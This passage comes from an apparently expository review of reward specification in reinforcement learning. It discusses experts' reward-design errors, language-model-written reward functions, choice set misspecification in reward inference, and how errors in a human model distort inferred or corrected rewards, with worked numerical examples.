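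In their grid experiment, 30 experts had an hour each for this process. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked, because every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the experts added rewards or penalties to guide the agent. The experts tried 4.1 reward functions on average. In the end, 83% had one that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% had one that worked in every layout.

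One expert gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. This ranks the situations sensibly, but the agent maximizes its total reward over a run. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a successful round trip, the agent walks nine steps at 0.5, eats for about ten steps at 1, then walks back hungry and thirsty for nine steps at −0.05. That totals about 14 over 28 steps, or 0.5 per step. The agent can earn about as much by staying at the water and never eating, and it avoids the 61% chance of getting thirsty before it reaches the food. If the food is only three steps away, a successful trip earns about 0.7 per step, and the reward function works.

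Most of the experts (83%) chose their numbers by rating how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up. This supports comparing whole runs, as PBRR does, because the principal then judges the result without having to predict a sum of rewards.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function can suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical. In another test, the same reward function led to about 232,000 steps without hunger during training with one algorithm and 107 with another.

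The finding that 68% of experts overfitted their reward functions is weaker evidence than these experiments. An expert counted as overfitting if any other function they had tried did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if the expert had used a different one. All but one of the 30 experts were students, and they worked on a single task. Still, the result is consistent with the failure of PBRR's repaired insulin proxy under longer training.

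### Describing the task in words

A principal could also describe the task in ordinary prose and have a language model write the reward function. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks, with two true reward functions for each. They measured how closely a reward function's ranking of 500 runs matched the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

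The language model received either no description of the goals, a description that a careful person might write, or a very detailed one. Another language model wrote the detailed description by reading the code of the true reward function and explaining it, including the exact trade-offs.

The detailed description often produced no better reward function than no description did. When the goal was to keep an insulin patient's health risk low, the match was 0.16 without a description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. These differences are well within the margin of error for three repetitions. Descriptions helped in other cases, such as when the goal in traffic was to maximise mean speed and the match rose from 0.67 with no description to 1.00 with the detailed one.

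A likely reason for the difference is that "mean speed" is already almost a formula. The detailed insulin description gives the exact trade-off between health risk and insulin use, but describes the curve that converts glucose readings into risk only as a non-linear transformation.

The researchers' own method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), uses the same descriptions to learn from comparisons of imaginary runs. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on the features. A language model that has the description then compares the runs. On the insulin patient's health risk, with the realistic description, EARS raised the match from 0.27 under direct prompting to 0.85. It also did better than direct prompting in most other cases, but worse on one of the traffic goals with the realistic description.

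For this insulin goal, then, the description contained enough information, but it was hard to turn straight into a formula. When the researchers skipped the features and used the simulator's raw measurements instead, with a program answering the comparisons, the match fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin goal and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. A language model could in principle also draw up the features that inverse reward design needs, which could reduce the work Bayesian methods ask of people.

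No people answered comparisons in this study. It is unclear whether people could judge imaginary runs, some of which may be physically impossible. In the experiments where a program supplied the answers, the researchers had fitted that program to the same 500 runs they used for scoring, which probably makes those results look better than they should.

Ranking a fixed set of runs well also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward function can have low error on its data and still lead to a policy with high regret, mainly because optimisation moves the agent away from the situations in the data. The same can happen with repaired proxies. PBRR partly addresses this by collecting new comparisons from each new policy, whereas EARS doesn't train a policy until it has chosen a reward function.

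### Options the person never considered

A choice reveals preferences only relative to the alternatives the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about those alternatives. In their example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

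Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot starts with a 10% probability that the shopper prefers flashy packs and a 90% probability that they prefer good value. Under each hypothesis the preferred pack is worth 2 more than the other, and the rationality constant is 1. A shopper who saw both packs would buy the flashy one 88% of the time under the first hypothesis and 12% under the second. A shopper who saw only one pack would buy it under either hypothesis, so the robot would learn nothing from the purchase.

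The table shows the probability the robot assigns to the shopper preferring flashy packs. In the last column, the robot assigns equal probability to the shopper seeing one pack or both, and assumes that the shopper sees the same number on every trip.

| Purchases of the flashy pack | Robot assumes both packs were seen | Robot knows only one was seen | Robot is unsure which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
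| 1 | 45% | 10% | 16% |
| 2 | 86% | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 10% | 16% |

The first robot keeps a proper posterior, but further evidence only makes it more confident in the wrong answer. A distribution does not protect against a possibility it leaves out, as with a faulty prior in an assistance game.

The last column shows what happens when the engineers include their doubts about the person in the distribution. The robot treats the shopper's blind spot as another unknown, so its estimate barely changes. If it then shows the shopper both packs and the shopper picks the cheaper one, the probability of a preference for flashy packs falls from 16% to about 3%. The first robot would need three such answers to get back to 10%. A method that keeps a single best guess could also use a better model of the shopper, but it would have to commit to one model.

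In simulated grids with lava and a goal, Freedman and colleagues made a robot assume the wrong set of demonstrations a person could choose from, then measured its loss relative to a robot that knew the right set. The median loss was zero for each of the five kinds of mistake they tested, because the robot usually chose an equally good route. The average loss was at most 0.23 for four of them. For the fifth it was 2.06, and in one case the loss was almost 25.

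In the fifth kind, the robot believes the person could have given a better demonstration than any they considered, and it also overlooks some that they did consider. The person's choice can then be the worst option in the robot's set. In one such case, the person chose the slightly better of two poor routes through lava. Every alternative in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes with a lot of lava.

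Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options instead of too few, since a larger set is more likely to contain something worse than what the person chose. In the peanut example, suppose the robot wrongly assumes there was also a third pack, just as flashy and even more expensive. The shopper's failure to buy it is then some evidence of thrift, and the first purchase raises the probability of a taste for flashy packs to 31% instead of 45%.

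Jeon and colleagues point out that this risk depends on the kind of evidence. In a comparison the person sees both options, so the robot knows what they are, but in a demonstration the options are implicit and the robot has to guess them.

Inverse reward design also treats the proxy as a choice from all the proxies the designer could have written, but the experts whom Booth and colleagues observed tried about four. If a designer never thought of penalising something, the method can treat the omission as deliberate. Active inverse reward design largely avoids this problem by having the designer choose from a short list of proxies.

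### Small errors in the model of behaviour

Even if a robot has the correct set of options, its model of how a person chooses among them can be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that very small errors in such a model can cause very large errors in the reward function a robot infers from a person's behaviour. They measure the error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0, where it ranks every policy the same way as the true reward function, to 1, where the two rankings are opposite.

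One of their results concerns the discount factor γ. If the robot's assumption about the person's discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, there are cases in which the error is at least 0.5. The reason is that behaviour leaves part of the reward function undetermined. For any function Φ of the state, these two reward functions lead to the same behaviour:

r(s, a, s′) and r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

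Along a run, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state. But they cancel only for the right γ. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.99 and the robot assumes 0.98. The robot may then infer a reward function that includes

0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.01Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless for a person with a discount factor of 0.99, but the last term is a penalty. If Φ is 1,000 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, the robot's reward function fits everything the person did but subtracts 10 for every step that ends in the kitchen.

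Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about the effects of the person's actions. But a wrong rationality constant does no harm on its own, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

These are worst cases. A robot that preferred small rewards would have no reason to choose a Φ of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still includes the true one.

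Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they too begin with a negative result. When actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot assumes, but whose true reward function is very different from the inferred one. However, this person's behaviour has to differ from the robot's assumptions at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

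They then prove that under two further assumptions the error stays in proportion:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour, averaged over the states the person visits. The first assumption is that one reward function fits the data best. The second, log-concavity, means roughly that if a higher reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising that reward further never makes vanilla a more likely choice. The constant c measures how strongly this holds. If both assumptions hold, a better model of people gives a stronger guarantee about the inferred reward.

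The guarantee can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 400. For comparison, if one policy takes the first of two actions 99% of the time and another takes it 1% of the time, the divergence between them is only about 4.5.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In small grids and a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards how these people played.

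But each of these experiments had only one unknown number to infer, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so they could not include the kind of hidden term that causes trouble in Skalse and Abate's proof. Skalse and Abate also object that in practice the data rarely single out one reward function, and that squared error is a poor measure because two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders.

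The two papers are compatible. A slightly wrong model of people probably does limited damage when the reward function has few unknowns, but it can do a great deal when the reward function is unrestricted. Features and priors take effort to specify. One benefit is that they rule out most of the strange reward functions that would fit the same behaviour, although they do harm if they also rule out the true one.

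### The same errors in a correction

These proofs are about demonstrations, but methods that correct a proxy from preferences also depend on a model of people. PBRR and residual reward models assume that the principal compares discounted returns and makes mistakes at a known rate.

Suppose the principal in the traffic task cares equally about every step of a 300-step run, but PBRR assumes a discount factor of 0.99. PBRR's model then gives the last step only about 5% of the weight of the first. If the principal considers an event at the last step as bad as a reward of −2, the correction there has to be about −40 to explain that preference. If the same event can also happen early in a run, the agent will avoid it as if it were 20 times as bad as the principal considers it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 0.99 both to generate the answers and to interpret them, so their experiments do not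 test this error.

A wrong rationality constant also does more harm here than in Skalse and Abate's setting. When a method learns the whole reward function from behaviour, the mistake rescales everything equally. A correcting method learns only the correction from people, so the mistake rescales the correction but not the proxy. For example, suppose blocking the ramp is worse than merging by 2, but the principal's answers are twice as noisy as the model assumes. The principal then prefers merging 73% of the time instead of 88%, and the fitted difference is only 1. If blocking also brings a separate benefit that the proxy correctly values at 1.5, the agent blocks the ramp, although merging is better by 0.5 overall. This may partly explain why PBRR did worse on the tomato grid when the answers became twice as noisy.

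The proxy limits some of the damage from a wrong assumption. An unrestricted reward function can contain large hidden terms that are consistent with the data, but the penalties in PBRR and the limits in residual reward models discourage or rule out many of them. These restrictions act much like a prior centred on the proxy, and they help only if the proxy is roughly right wherever people's answers are missing or misleading.

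The occupancy penalty uses no human answers, so wrong assumptions about how people choose don't affect it, but errors in the assumed correlation can.
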